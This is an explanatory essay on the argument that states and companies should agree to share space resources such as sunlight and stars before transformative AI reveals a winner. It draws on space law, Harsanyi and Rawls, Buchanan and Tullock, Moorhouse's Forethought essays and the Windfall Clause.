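# The veil-of-ignorance argument for agreeing how to share space resources before transformative AI

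## What would be shared, and what transformative AI changes

According to the veil-of-ignorance argument for sharing space resources, states and companies will accept a fair division of what lies beyond Earth only while none of them knows who will be able to take it. Once advanced AI has put one of them clearly ahead, that leader can take nearly everything without a deal, so it has no reason to make one. On this view, governments should settle the division now. One objection is that the likely winner is already visible, in which case it is too late for such a deal. Another is that negotiators may each feel confident of winning even when the outcome is open, and so be unwilling to compromise.

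The argument is named after the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in moral philosophy in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will hold under them. Its fullest statement is *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Moorhouse imagines the United States and China agreeing to share future resources while each is still unsure which of them would otherwise dominate. Moorhouse guesses that this kind of early agreement is the most promising of those considered in the essay, and also the hardest to bring about.

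### Space resources

Space resources are the energy, matter and territory beyond Earth, from lunar ice and asteroids to sunlight and other stars. They differ enormously in size. The nearest are on the Moon and the near-Earth asteroids, which hold water, helium-3 and rare minerals. *Race for Space Law*, an article by Ari, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, distinguishes two uses for these nearby resources. They can be used in space as rocket propellant, energy or life-support gases, or brought back to Earth and sold.

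Sunlight is a far larger resource. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. (The fraction is the square of Earth's radius divided by four times the square of its distance from the Sun, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.) *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts human energy production at roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Multiplying the two fractions shows that the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as people now produce.

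The resources to be shared also include other stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes from Earth could eventually reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. The minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute, which would be little for a civilisation that used a good part of the Sun's energy. The probes would take about a decade to reach the nearest ten star systems and up to 30 billion years to reach most of the galaxies. So nearly everything at stake in the argument is sunlight and stars, while current legal disputes concern lunar ice and asteroid metal.

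Almost none of these resources matter economically yet, because they cost so much to reach. According to *Space governance*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the price of launching a kilogram fell over four decades from about $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. SpaceX aims for about $10. The same profile values the private space industry at just over $300 billion and government space budgets at about $70 billion. Ari uses a broader count of $630 billion, still well under 1% of world output. Practically none of that money comes from selling anything mined off Earth. Missions bring back material by the kilogram; a Chinese lander, for example, returned about two kilograms of soil from the far side of the Moon.

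### How a temporary lead could become permanent

On present trends, people could wait centuries to settle who owns the Sun's energy. The argument is urgent because of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI could open the way to space by advancing research, then industry, and then equipment that copies itself.

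The first change would be to research. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does AI research and compresses decades of technical progress into years or months. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for one on growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because the stock of chips for running models grew about 2.5-fold and each chip did about ten times as much work. While AI does little of the research, its faster growth barely affects the total. Once AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers, total research effort starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

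MacAskill and Moorhouse judge it more likely than not that a century of technical progress will happen in a decade. They calculate that this would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over the ten years, allowing for discoveries getting harder as a field matures and for researchers working in parallel duplicating one another's work. They then raise the requirement to about 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and laboratory equipment, which AI cannot speed up as easily as thinking. In their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, research effort still rises ten-million-fold.

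Industrial growth would then speed up too. Factories today need people, so the supply of people limits how fast production can grow, however many machines there are. If AI can direct the work and robots can do it, that limit goes away, and the industrial base can expand itself by building more mines, power plants, chip factories and robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer from current rates of building factories and robots that output could double every few years or even months. They cite living things, which copy themselves in days or weeks, as evidence that faster doubling is physically possible, but they do not claim to know how fast growth would be at its peak.

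The last step is to send such a system off the planet. 80,000 Hours suggests that a launch would need to carry only a seed, a small set of machines that builds the rest, and then more seeds, from local rock and sunlight. Launch cost would stop being the obstacle because most of the mass would never have to leave the ground. Repeated doubling also makes the astronomical figures less remote than they look. Going from present human energy production to the entire output of the Sun takes about 44 doublings, which is 44 years if industry doubles every year and less than four years if it doubles every month.

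The evidence gets weaker with each step in this chain. Measured trends support the first, the second extrapolates from manufacturing on Earth, and the third has no working example except life, which has never had to cope with hard radiation or shed waste heat in a vacuum. However, the timing argument doesn't need the whole chain to hold. It requires that someone might become able to take space resources on a large scale within the lifetime of an agreement signed today, and that the parties take this possibility seriously. It also assumes that people stay in control of their AI systems, which MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as a separate, unsolved problem.

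A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to take most future resources whatever the others do. In Moorhouse's US–China example, one power gains the advantage and then takes the resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe the reverse order, in which a country or company with a temporary technological lead expands off Earth first and gains the advantage from the resources it acquires there. Its industry outgrows everyone else's without any fighting and without making anyone poorer in absolute terms. They compare this to Russia, which grew from a regional tsardom in the 1500s to an empire by 1900, partly through better military technology, and owes much of its power today to the territory it acquired then.

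The advantage of a head start in space depends less on its length in calendar time than on how many times industry can double during it. Suppose two rivals' industries in space both double every T months, and the first rival starts L months earlier. The first rival's industry then stays larger by a factor of 2 to the power L/T. With a one-year lead and a one-year doubling time, the factor is 2, so when the available sunlight runs out the leader holds two thirds of it, which is a large share but hardly domination. With the same lead and a one-month doubling time, the factor is 4,096, and the latecomer ends up with about a fortieth of one per cent. This calculation leaves out trade, sabotage and imitation, any of which could narrow the gap. It also assumes a constant doubling time. If growth instead speeds up as industry gets larger, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible, the leader's share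 keeps rising even when both rivals follow the same path.

Arriving first may bring other benefits. Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss several in a podcast episode that Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter carried in November 2026: first choice of scarce orbital slots, more chances to test and correct designs, better space robotics, and a stock of material that nobody has to launch from Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that a star system is easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever settles one first could keep it indefinitely.

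This is why timing matters so much to the argument. In Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter companion to the essay on early agreements, Moorhouse suggests that rivals may never again be as equally uncertain about certain lasting questions as they are at the start of an intelligence explosion. Before it begins, several parties can still imagine either winning or losing, but partway through, growth figures may already show who is winning.

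### The law in late 2026

International law could in principle slow a grab for space resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if taking them exclusively clearly broke the law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. Under current law, those countries would have trouble identifying which rule had been broken.

The main agreement is the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, whose members include the United States, Russia and China. Two of its articles bear on resources. Under Article I, the exploration and use of space are "the province of all mankind", to be carried out for the benefit of all countries, and every state may freely explore and use space whatever its level of development. Under Article II, space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation" through use, occupation, a claim of sovereignty or any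 other means.

The treaty does not define "use", and the two articles support different answers about who may own extracted material. Ari sets out two readings. The narrow reading is that Article II forbids a state to claim the Moon or any other body as its territory, but a miner may own what it extracts, as a trawler owns its catch without owning the sea. The wide reading extends the ban to the resources themselves, even after a miner has extracted them. Ari reports that early drafts of the treaty favour the wide reading. States that want a mining industry have adopted the narrow one.

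Even the wide reading would only restrict what a state may own. It would leave open how resources are divided and who receives the proceeds if mining goes ahead. The phrase about the benefit of all countries comes closest to a sharing rule, but it doesn't specify percentages, a fund or recipients. Neither article limits how much sunlight one state may collect.

National laws have partly filled the gap, all by allowing ownership of space resources. In 2015 the United States passed the first such law, which gives its citizens and companies property rights in the resources they extract. Luxembourg declared in a 2017 law that space resources can be appropriated. The United Arab Emirates passed its own law in 2023, which according to 80,000 Hours protects any company with a headquarters or subsidiary in the country. Japan has a similar law. Each law binds only those under the jurisdiction of the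 state that passed it, and none can settle what the treaty means for everyone else. But if enough states pass similar laws and come to regard the practice as legally correct, it could become customary international law, which arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it.

The Artemis Accords push the same way. NASA and the US State Department drew up these principles for conduct in space with seven other governments in 2020. Four of the eight founders listed in SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* have ownership laws of their own: the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan. One of the ten principles holds that extracting and using space resources complies with the Outer Space Treaty. Membership grew from 53 states in January 2025 to 77 on 19 October 2026, when Uzbekistan signed (Shaw 2026, *NASA Welcomes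 Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

The number of signatures is a poor measure of how much the Accords can do, because they are not legally binding. They also cover only the civil activities of governments, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026). This leaves out companies and national security programmes, where an AI-driven expansion would most likely start. China and Russia have declined to sign, according to The Space Review, an online magazine, and are building a rival framework around their planned International Lunar Research Station. China has signed more than 170 cooperation agreements for that project by Ari's count. It has no ownership law like the American one, and Ari reports that experts doubt it will pass one soon, since such a law might weaken the state's control over what its missions bring back.

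The Moon Agreement of 1979 set more demanding rules on natural resources, but the major space powers did not join it, and a United Nations working group on the subject is moving slowly. As a result, no rule in force among the leading space powers divides the proceeds of space resources. Where the law assigns ownership of the resources at all, it assigns it to whoever extracts them, so any state considering a sharing deal today has to compare it with a default in which the first to arrive keeps what it takes.

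## Hypothetical and real ignorance of one's position

Behind the veil of ignorance, people only pretend not to know who they are. Governments negotiating over space resources know which countries they govern, but cannot foresee how those countries will fare. Some economists use the term "veil of uncertainty" for this real but partial ignorance about the effects of a lasting rule. The two veils are easy to confuse because both seem to lead selfish people to fair rules, but only the veil of uncertainty helps to predict what governments will sign.

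### Harsanyi, Rawls and the veil of ignorance

The economist John Harsanyi used the thought experiment in papers of 1953 and 1955 to separate moral judgements from selfish ones. Someone who prefers one society to another may just expect to do better in it. Harsanyi therefore supposed that the person has an equal chance of ending up in each position in whichever society they choose. Another economist, William Vickrey, had independently sketched the idea in a single paragraph in 1945, according to *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001). In Harsanyi's 1955 version, unlike Vickrey's, the chooser also doesn't know their own tastes and has to value each position as the person in it would.

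Harsanyi's conclusion follows from the standard theory of choice under risk. Utility measures how much a person values an outcome. A rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In a society of n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, an equal chance of being in each position has an expected utility of (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, which is the society's average utility. The chooser therefore picks the society with the highest average. If every option has the same number of people, that society also has the highest total utility.

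In a 1955 passage quoted in the online essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi wrote that this needed no extra ethical assumption. Mongin is less convinced and divides the reasoning into two steps, from impartiality to ignorance and from ignorance to equal chances. Neither step is logically compelling, but the second is easier to attack because it relies on the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nobody has grounds to favour any of them.

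In *The Original Position*, a chapter of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls describes choosers who know the general facts of economics and psychology, but not their own place in society or the odds of any place. Rawls has them follow the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. For the design of a society, this leads to the difference principle, which accepts inequalities only if they make the worst-off as well off as possible.

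A small example shows how much the two approaches can differ. Suppose three states will end a race into space as leader, runner-up and latecomer. Before the race starts, they choose between no sharing, a light levy on gains and a heavy levy. A heavier levy weakens the incentive to mine, so the states gain fewer resources in total. Each state's utility is the square root of its resources, so an extra unit matters less to a state that already has many. The table gives resources, with utility in brackets.

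| Rule | Leader | Runner-up | Latecomer | Average resources | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 196 (14) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 65.3 | 4.7 |
| Light levy | 100 (10) | 64 (8) | 16 (4) | 60.0 | 7.3 |
| Heavy levy | 49 (7) | 36 (6) | 25 (5) | 36.7 | 6.0 |

A chooser who cared only about average resources would reject both levies. Harsanyi's chooser maximises average utility and so picks the light levy. Rawls's chooser considers only the worst position and so picks the heavy levy, which raises the latecomer from 16 units to 25 but makes the total 39% smaller than under the light levy. Rawls would object to the example because the difference principle applies to a society's basic institutions, not to allotting amounts of something to given parties. He also expects other principles of justice to rule out such stark trade-offs in practice.

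Choosers who don't know the probabilities could still use a rule other than maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021), an article in the philosophy journal *Manuscrito*, lists four rules for choosing without probabilities. Two are Harsanyi's equal chances and maximin. A third, minimax regret, measures how far each result falls short of the best available in the same position, then selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the example, it selects the light levy, whose largest shortfall is 4 utility points, compared with 7 for the heavy levy and 8 for no sharing. The fourth, Hurwicz's criterion, takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes and selects the option with the highest average. It selects the heavy levy if the weight on the best outcome is below a quarter, the light levy if it is between a quarter and a half, and no sharing if it is above a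 half. To reach maximin, Rawls therefore also has to assume that the choosers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum and that the alternatives could leave them in an intolerable position.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued against maximin with an everyday example. You can have a dull, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a crash, so maximin rules it out, however small the risk. People don't make decisions this way, and neither do governments, so expected utility is a more plausible description of how states choose than maximin.

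Equal chances also raise a practical difficulty. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, a reply to the philosopher Lara Buchak, argues that her use of equal chances works only if the choosers know how many people each principle would put in each social class. The table above avoids the problem by assuming one leader, one runner-up and one latecomer, but nobody can say how many of each a real expansion into space would produce.

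### The veil of uncertainty

In a different tradition, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), considers self-interested people choosing the rules by which their group will later make decisions. Each person knows their own identity and interests, but not which side they will be on in a long series of future votes. A rule that favours one faction might help them on one occasion and hurt them on the next, so each does best to support rules that work well for an average member.

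Buchanan and Tullock check this by asking when someone would do better to hold out for a partisan rule. That person would have to predict which issues will come up, know how a generally good rule would settle them, and find another rule that settles some of them more favourably. They would also have to know that these gains outweigh any losses on the other issues, and everyone else would have to agree to the rule. Buchanan and Tullock think people often have enough foresight about particular issues, but doubt that anyone could meet all the conditions together. Requiring everyone's agreement is a strong assumption within a country, but it is closer to reality between states, since a treaty binds only those that accept it.

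Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, identify two features of a rule that make its effects harder to foresee. One is generality. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in milk subsidies, but might support a rule that ends political interference with all prices, because its overall effect on the farm is much less clear. The other is permanence, since interests are harder to predict over decades than over months. This suggests that the winners from a rule about everything beyond Earth for the next century would be far less obvious than the winners from a rule about the ice in one lunar crater over the next five years.

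Uncertainty pushes people towards fair rules because it makes them want to avoid disaster. Brennan and Buchanan imagine a lottery that picks one citizen to decide alone who goes to prison and for how long. Every citizen has the same chance of winning, yet nearly all would reject the scheme, because they could lose far more under someone else's power than they could gain by holding it. A race for a decisive strategic advantage resembles this lottery if states also think they could lose far more than they could gain. The reasoning depends on risk aversion, the preference for a guaranteed amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. A state that isn't risk-averse could refuse to share even if it were completely uncertain who would win.

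### Legal devices that create uncertainty

Constitution writers sometimes create this kind of uncertainty on purpose. In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, Vermeule (2001) notes that Rawls's method hides from the decision-maker whether they are A or B, while actual constitutions usually let people know which they are but obscure which of them will gain. For example, an official who regulates the stock market and keeps their savings in a blind trust can't tell whether a decision will make them richer or poorer.

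Vermeule describes four devices that make lawmakers less certain how a rule will affect them. Lawmakers can apply the rule only to future events, word it in general terms, make it hard to repeal, or delay its start. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next election to the House of Representatives, by which time those who voted for it may have lost their seats.

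Delaying the start of a rule addresses a weakness of relying only on the rule lasting a long time. People usually give less weight to distant benefits, and they can foresee the near future fairly well. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the first 20 years of a constant, endless stream of benefits make up about 62% of its present value. A state that could predict its position for those 20 years would judge a permanent rule mainly by what it already knew. If the rule started only after 20 years, those predictable years would no longer count.

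Appeals to an uncertain future have a discouraging record. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, George Mason told the delegates that even the richest of them should protect the poor, since their descendants would soon be spread across the lowest classes. Gouverneur Morris added that nobody could be sure which state they or their children would live in a year later. Vermeule judges that such arguments largely failed. Many delegates from large and small states pursued their short-term interests, and the convention settled major questions partly by open bargaining.

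The online essay *Are we in an Original Position regarding the interests of our descendants* applies similar reasoning to descendants 200 or 2,000 years from now. The reasoning suits families better than governments, because a government normally expects its citizens' descendants to remain its citizens.

Transformative AI could make discounting less of a problem. An intelligence explosion in the next decade would bring the unpredictable period close enough to matter even to an impatient government. Negotiators could also agree that a sharing rule takes effect only after a specified event, such as the first time any party collects more than a stated amount of energy in space. Vermeule counts this as a form of delay.

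A drawback of these devices, as Vermeule points out, is that people who cannot tell whether they stand to gain have less reason to act. The uncertainty that makes governments willing to accept a sharing rule could also leave none of them motivated enough to propose one.

### Why the timing argument needs real uncertainty

For Rawls, a principle is right if people in the original position would agree to it, whether or not anyone ever does. *The Original Position* includes the example of a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the greatest average happiness, and that behind the veil he would have chosen to maximise average happiness even at the risk of becoming a slave himself. Rawls thinks the slaves would be wrong to reply that no such choice ever took place, because the "contract doctrine is purely hypothetical". He thinks the slaveholder is mistaken about what people in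 the original position would choose.

The veil of ignorance can therefore justify a division of space resources that no government would accept. A refusal would show only that the government was acting unjustly. The veil of uncertainty instead supports a prediction that self-interested parties will consent when they can't foresee their position, and a refusal is evidence against that prediction. The timing argument depends on this prediction because it is about what states will accept and when.

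The argument for agreeing before transformative AI also requires that the parties' ignorance will later end. Rawls observes that, behind the veil of ignorance, reasoning about how things have turned out is essentially the same as reasoning about how they will turn out. A government that already controlled most of the Sun's energy could therefore perform the thought experiment as well as any government today, and should reach the same answer, so neither Rawls nor Harsanyi gives a reason to hurry.

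In RAND's commentary *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022), Douglas Ligor and Luke Matthews use Rawls's term for real ignorance. They recommend agreeing on rules for asteroid mining now, because nobody yet knows which country or company will profit first. They prefer real ignorance to the imagined kind because people find it so hard to forget their own race, sex or wealth. Their argument is much closer to Buchanan's than to Rawls's, although Rawls's wording makes the two easy to confuse, since people in *A Theory of Justice* "decide in advance" how to regulate their claims on one another. Using Rawls's term does some harm, because Ligor and Matthews go on to describe today's rule makers as completely ignorant of their future position, which is true of Rawls's choosers but not of any actual government.

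### Cake, baseball and a rich state

When one child cuts a cake and another chooses a piece, the cutter knows that a 60–40 cut means getting 40, and so makes the pieces equal. The result is usually fair, and people often cite it as a simple veil of ignorance, but the cutter has no uncertainty about who will get which piece. Harsanyi describes maximin as judging a society as if one were sure to be its worst-off member, and the cutter really is sure to get the smaller piece. If a coin toss assigned the pieces after the cut, the cutter would expect 50 on average from any cut, and only a risk-averse cutter would insist on equal halves. Cutting and choosing also depends on someone who guarantees the other child first pick, whereas in space the leader might both cut and choose.

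In Ligor and Matthews's baseball example, if the teams wait until a ball hits the foul pole to decide whether that counts as a home run, each will argue for the answer that helps it. Before the game, they can agree easily. The uncertainty here is real, since both teams know who they are but neither knows who will hit that ball. Buchanan and Tullock make the same comparison with players who discuss the rules before a game.

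A baseball rule is easier to agree on than a sharing treaty, though. The rule takes nothing from the winner and applies to both teams many times, so luck tends to even out. A sharing treaty is more like two finalists agreeing before their match to split the prize money. They would play only once, and the stronger player might well refuse.

A rich state asked to imagine being poor still knows that it is rich, so its interests stay the same. It may find the exercise morally persuasive, and psychologists have tested whether such exercises change people's judgements. *The Veil of Implausibility*, an essay on the website Bet On It, questions whether what people would accept in ignorance is a plausible moral standard. Buchanan and Tullock argue that members of a dominant group would never, on purely economic grounds, choose rules that gave the less fortunate an equal part in government. They make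 an exception where people can move between groups. Similarly, a rich state's calculation would change if it came to believe that it could really end up poor, for example because transformative AI controlled by others might make its present wealth insignificant.

### What real parties already know

In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Moorhouse concedes that the analogy with Harsanyi and Rawls is imperfect, because parties to an early deal face "a partial veil, not a complete one". Moorhouse argues that the more evenly the parties share their ignorance, the more their agreement should resemble one that maximises welfare. This does not settle whether partial ignorance is enough for fair terms. Moorhouse also notes a dispute over whether Harsanyi's result is genuinely utilitarian without assuming that utility can be compared between people.

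Parties already know their present strength, so a country with no rockets and no advanced AI industry can be fairly sure that it won't lead. In the earlier example, a state certain to be the latecomer prefers the heavy levy even without a veil, because it then gets 25 units instead of 16. Most countries therefore have a self-interested reason to support a sharing rule. Uncertainty about who will lead can change minds only in the few countries that might lead.

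States also know their allies. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning requires that nobody can predict permanent coalitions, and they say it has little relevance to a society split into lasting blocs with one clearly ahead. The Artemis Accords signatories and the partners in China's lunar station already form two groups, though it's less clear that either will stay together or ahead.

Finally, parties have some idea of their chances, and this alone can prevent a deal. Suppose that a state in the example has a probability p of becoming the leader, and that the other two positions are equally likely if it doesn't. Its expected utility is then 14p without sharing, 6 + 4p with the light levy and 5.5 + 1.5p with the heavy levy. The state prefers the heavy levy to no sharing only if p is below 44%, and the light levy to no sharing only if p is below 60%. At 70% it would turn down both, even though it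 would have a 30% chance of ending up with nothing.

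## The argument, premise by premise

### Where the argument came from

The idea of agreeing on shares while nobody knows who will win appeared in writing about AI before Ligor and Matthews applied it to space. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) recommends that rival AI projects start collaborating early, when they can benefit from not knowing which of them stands to gain more. But few people take such a project seriously so far in advance, so Bostrom suggested starting with the principle that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals. This principle is easy to endorse because it commits nobody to a particular share.

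Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, turn the idea into an argument about insurance. Nobody is sure when advanced AI will arrive or who will build it, although some places are less likely to build it than others. Most actors value extra wealth less the more they already have, so they would benefit from a scheme that redistributed some of the winner's gains. Bostrom and colleagues extend the reasoning to power, suggesting that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

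The deadline and the application to space come from a RAND commentary by Ligor and Matthews, which doesn't mention AI. Their clearest example is orbital debris. Countries won't agree to pay for a clean-up in proportion to the debris they have already made, because each knows roughly what its bill would be. They might agree to pay in proportion to future debris, since nobody knows who will produce most of it. For asteroids, Ligor and Matthews propose that developing countries receive part of the profits after the first miners have covered their costs. A body like the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining and distributes its benefits, could run the scheme. Ligor and Matthews think it will be too late to agree once a company has set up a mine.

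Their historical evidence is weaker. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty banned contamination of potentially habitable places in space before anyone had found one. NASA complied in 2017 by destroying its Cassini probe to avoid contaminating Saturn's moon Enceladus, which had turned out to have a warm, salty ocean. But NASA gave up only an old probe, while a rule about sharing profits could cost the winner a fortune.

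*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, connects AI and space. It suggests that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, but after the race the winner would no longer have this reason to share.

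According to Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, this requires that both powers are risk-averse, that both understand that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage if they make no deal, and that they agree on each side's chances of gaining it. Moorhouse compares the deal to insuring a house against lightning. The owner and the insurer can both gain from a policy, but only if they agree to it before lightning strikes.

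### The premises and what depends on them

The argument can be set out in seven premises. The first six support the claim that every party would accept a sharing deal today.

1. Space resources are vast and divisible.
2. Without a deal, one party may take most of them.
3. No party knows which one that will be.
4. Each party is risk-averse about its share.
5. Each party believes the first three premises.
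6. Each party expects the others to keep a deal.

So each party would accept some sharing deal now. The last premise adds the deadline.

7. A party that knows it has won has no reason to share.

So the parties must agree to share now or never.

Sunlight and stars are easy to divide, but a government may care more about being the strongest power than about how much energy it collects. Two rivals can't both be the strongest, so if that is what they really want, the most they could do is draw lots for it. Governments would also hardly bother to negotiate if space resources were small compared with what they already have, because they would risk little by losing the race.

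A deal would also be less attractive if the race left everyone with a decent share. As calculated earlier, a rival that starts a year late still gets a third of the available sunlight if industry doubles once a year, and it might prefer that share to years of negotiation. The fear of ending up with almost nothing depends on a long lead, fast doubling or a winner willing to use force.

The parties don't have to be equally unsure who will win. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that even if the United States were ahead in AI, it would do much better with 80% of a very large pie than with an 80% chance of the whole pie. But a party certain of winning would accept only a deal that gave it practically everything.

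A party that isn't risk-averse could refuse to share however unsure it was of winning. *Superintelligence 28* gives a reason to doubt that parties will stay so risk-averse. In future, resources might buy extra time to live, rather than entertainments that nobody has time for, so people might keep wanting more. A party that doesn't mind risk could still want a deal if racing is dangerous or expensive, because sharing would then leave more to divide.

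The argument has to include the parties' beliefs because governments act on what they expect, whether or not they are right. Forethought reports that the relevant parties don't seriously discuss how to govern a large expansion into space, presumably because they see almost no chance of one within 10 to 30 years. That keeps them from negotiating, but it could also make some concessions easy to obtain, since a government gives up nothing it values by renouncing stars it never expects to reach. Forethought suggests that new space laws include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and thinks the clause might meet little resistance. However, a government that signed without taking the stakes seriously might want to reopen the question once it began to take them seriously.

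The whole argument depends on trusting the winner to keep its promise. If the winner will break it, the promise is worth nothing to the loser, however uncertain both were when they made it. A winner with no reason to share also has no reason to keep an earlier promise to share, unless the promise has changed its situation, for example by giving someone else the power to enforce it. So the more confident we are that a known winner would refuse to make a deal, the more we should doubt that it would keep one made earlier.

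Even if the first six premises all hold, they show only that there is some division every party prefers to racing. That division could be very unequal.

### Would a known winner refuse to share?

The claim about timing has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, parties can agree to share only before they know who will win. On the weak reading, they agree more readily, and on more equal terms, the less they know about who will win.

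In Forethought's short version of the essay, Moorhouse warns that rivals must make deals to share space resources "early, or never". In Moorhouse's mathematical model, however, the opportunity shrinks gradually. Some deal benefits both powers until one is certain to win, although the terms become more lopsided as one side pulls ahead.

Ligor and Matthews also write as if there were a sharp deadline for agreement. But they expect a profit-sharing rule to give well-resourced states benefits that include limited rights to a mining territory, predictable costs and less risk of conflict. A company that had already landed on an asteroid would still want all of these. It would bargain harder over the percentage, but it wouldn't necessarily refuse to pay.

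A winner might also share because sharing would cost it so little. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which takes only about six doublings, 5% of its output would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year. They also imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. Whether that state gave anything at all would matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%.

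This possibility comes from the same fact that makes risk aversion plausible. If extra resources matter little to a party that already has plenty, the winner can give some away with little loss. For example, a state that values every tenfold increase in its resources equally would lose less than a twentieth of the value of one such increase by giving away 10% of everything it owns. It is therefore hard to hold both that states are very risk-averse about space resources and that a winner would refuse to give any away.

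But the winner may not share, even if it would give up little by doing so. A winner that doesn't care about the losers will give them nothing, and one that cares a little will still decide what they get. Everyone would probably live comfortably on Earth, but the losers would have no say in what happens beyond it. A deal made while rivals are still unsure who will win could give each its own territory and power. Someone worried mainly about poverty therefore has less reason to seek an early deal than someone worried about one government controlling the future.

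A leader may also have to share because its rivals can still hurt it. Being ahead in AI or space industry doesn't protect a country from nuclear weapons, sabotage or a blockade of the chips it needs. While these threats remain, the leader can gain by sharing resources in exchange for peace. Moorhouse suggests that both sides might even want to preserve some way of disabling the other's capabilities, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable. Only a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore its rivals' threats, and a government could know it was ahead for years before it gained that advantage.

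The weak reading is therefore much better supported. The strong reading applies only to the final stage, when a leader is certain of winning and safe from everyone else. Even then, the leader might give something away.

The choice between the strong and weak readings affects how long an early agreement should last. Forethought doubts that anyone yet has the wisdom to decide how to use space resources, and favours commitments that expire unless the parties renew them, for example after 20 years. On the strong reading, such an agreement is nearly worthless if the winner emerges before it expires. On the weak reading, it is a reasonable compromise, though it has serious drawbacks. Moorhouse points out that whoever is stronger at renewal would get better terms, and that both sides might race to be the stronger one.

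### Companies and the Windfall Clause

Companies differ from states because courts can hold them to a contract and governments can tax them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies make a binding promise, before any of them has extraordinary profits, to donate part of any they later earn. It defines a windfall as annual profits of at least about 1% of world output.

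O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A company with profits of 2% of world output would owe about a tenth of them. When they wrote, only Saudi Aramco had estimated profits high enough to owe anything. The schedule applies to a company's total profits, which would presumably include income from space.

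The main reason to sign is that the promise costs little in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, those payments cost about $650 million today in 2010 dollars, compared with the $414 million given by the largest corporate donor of 2015. In return, the company could expect public goodwill, easier recruitment and less risk that governments would heavily tax or seize its assets.

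Companies would sign for a different reason from states. Rival states that agree to share insure one another against losing, but a company that signs the Windfall Clause has no claim on the winner's profits if it loses, because the donations go to good causes. It can afford to sign even if it isn't risk-averse, because it probably won't have to pay.

Signing early also makes the promise easier to defend in court. The directors of an American company must act in its interests, and courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, expect its donations to be reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company makes it. If directors first proposed donating hundreds of billions of dollars after the profits had arrived, a court might find the donation unreasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive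 because a company with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign.

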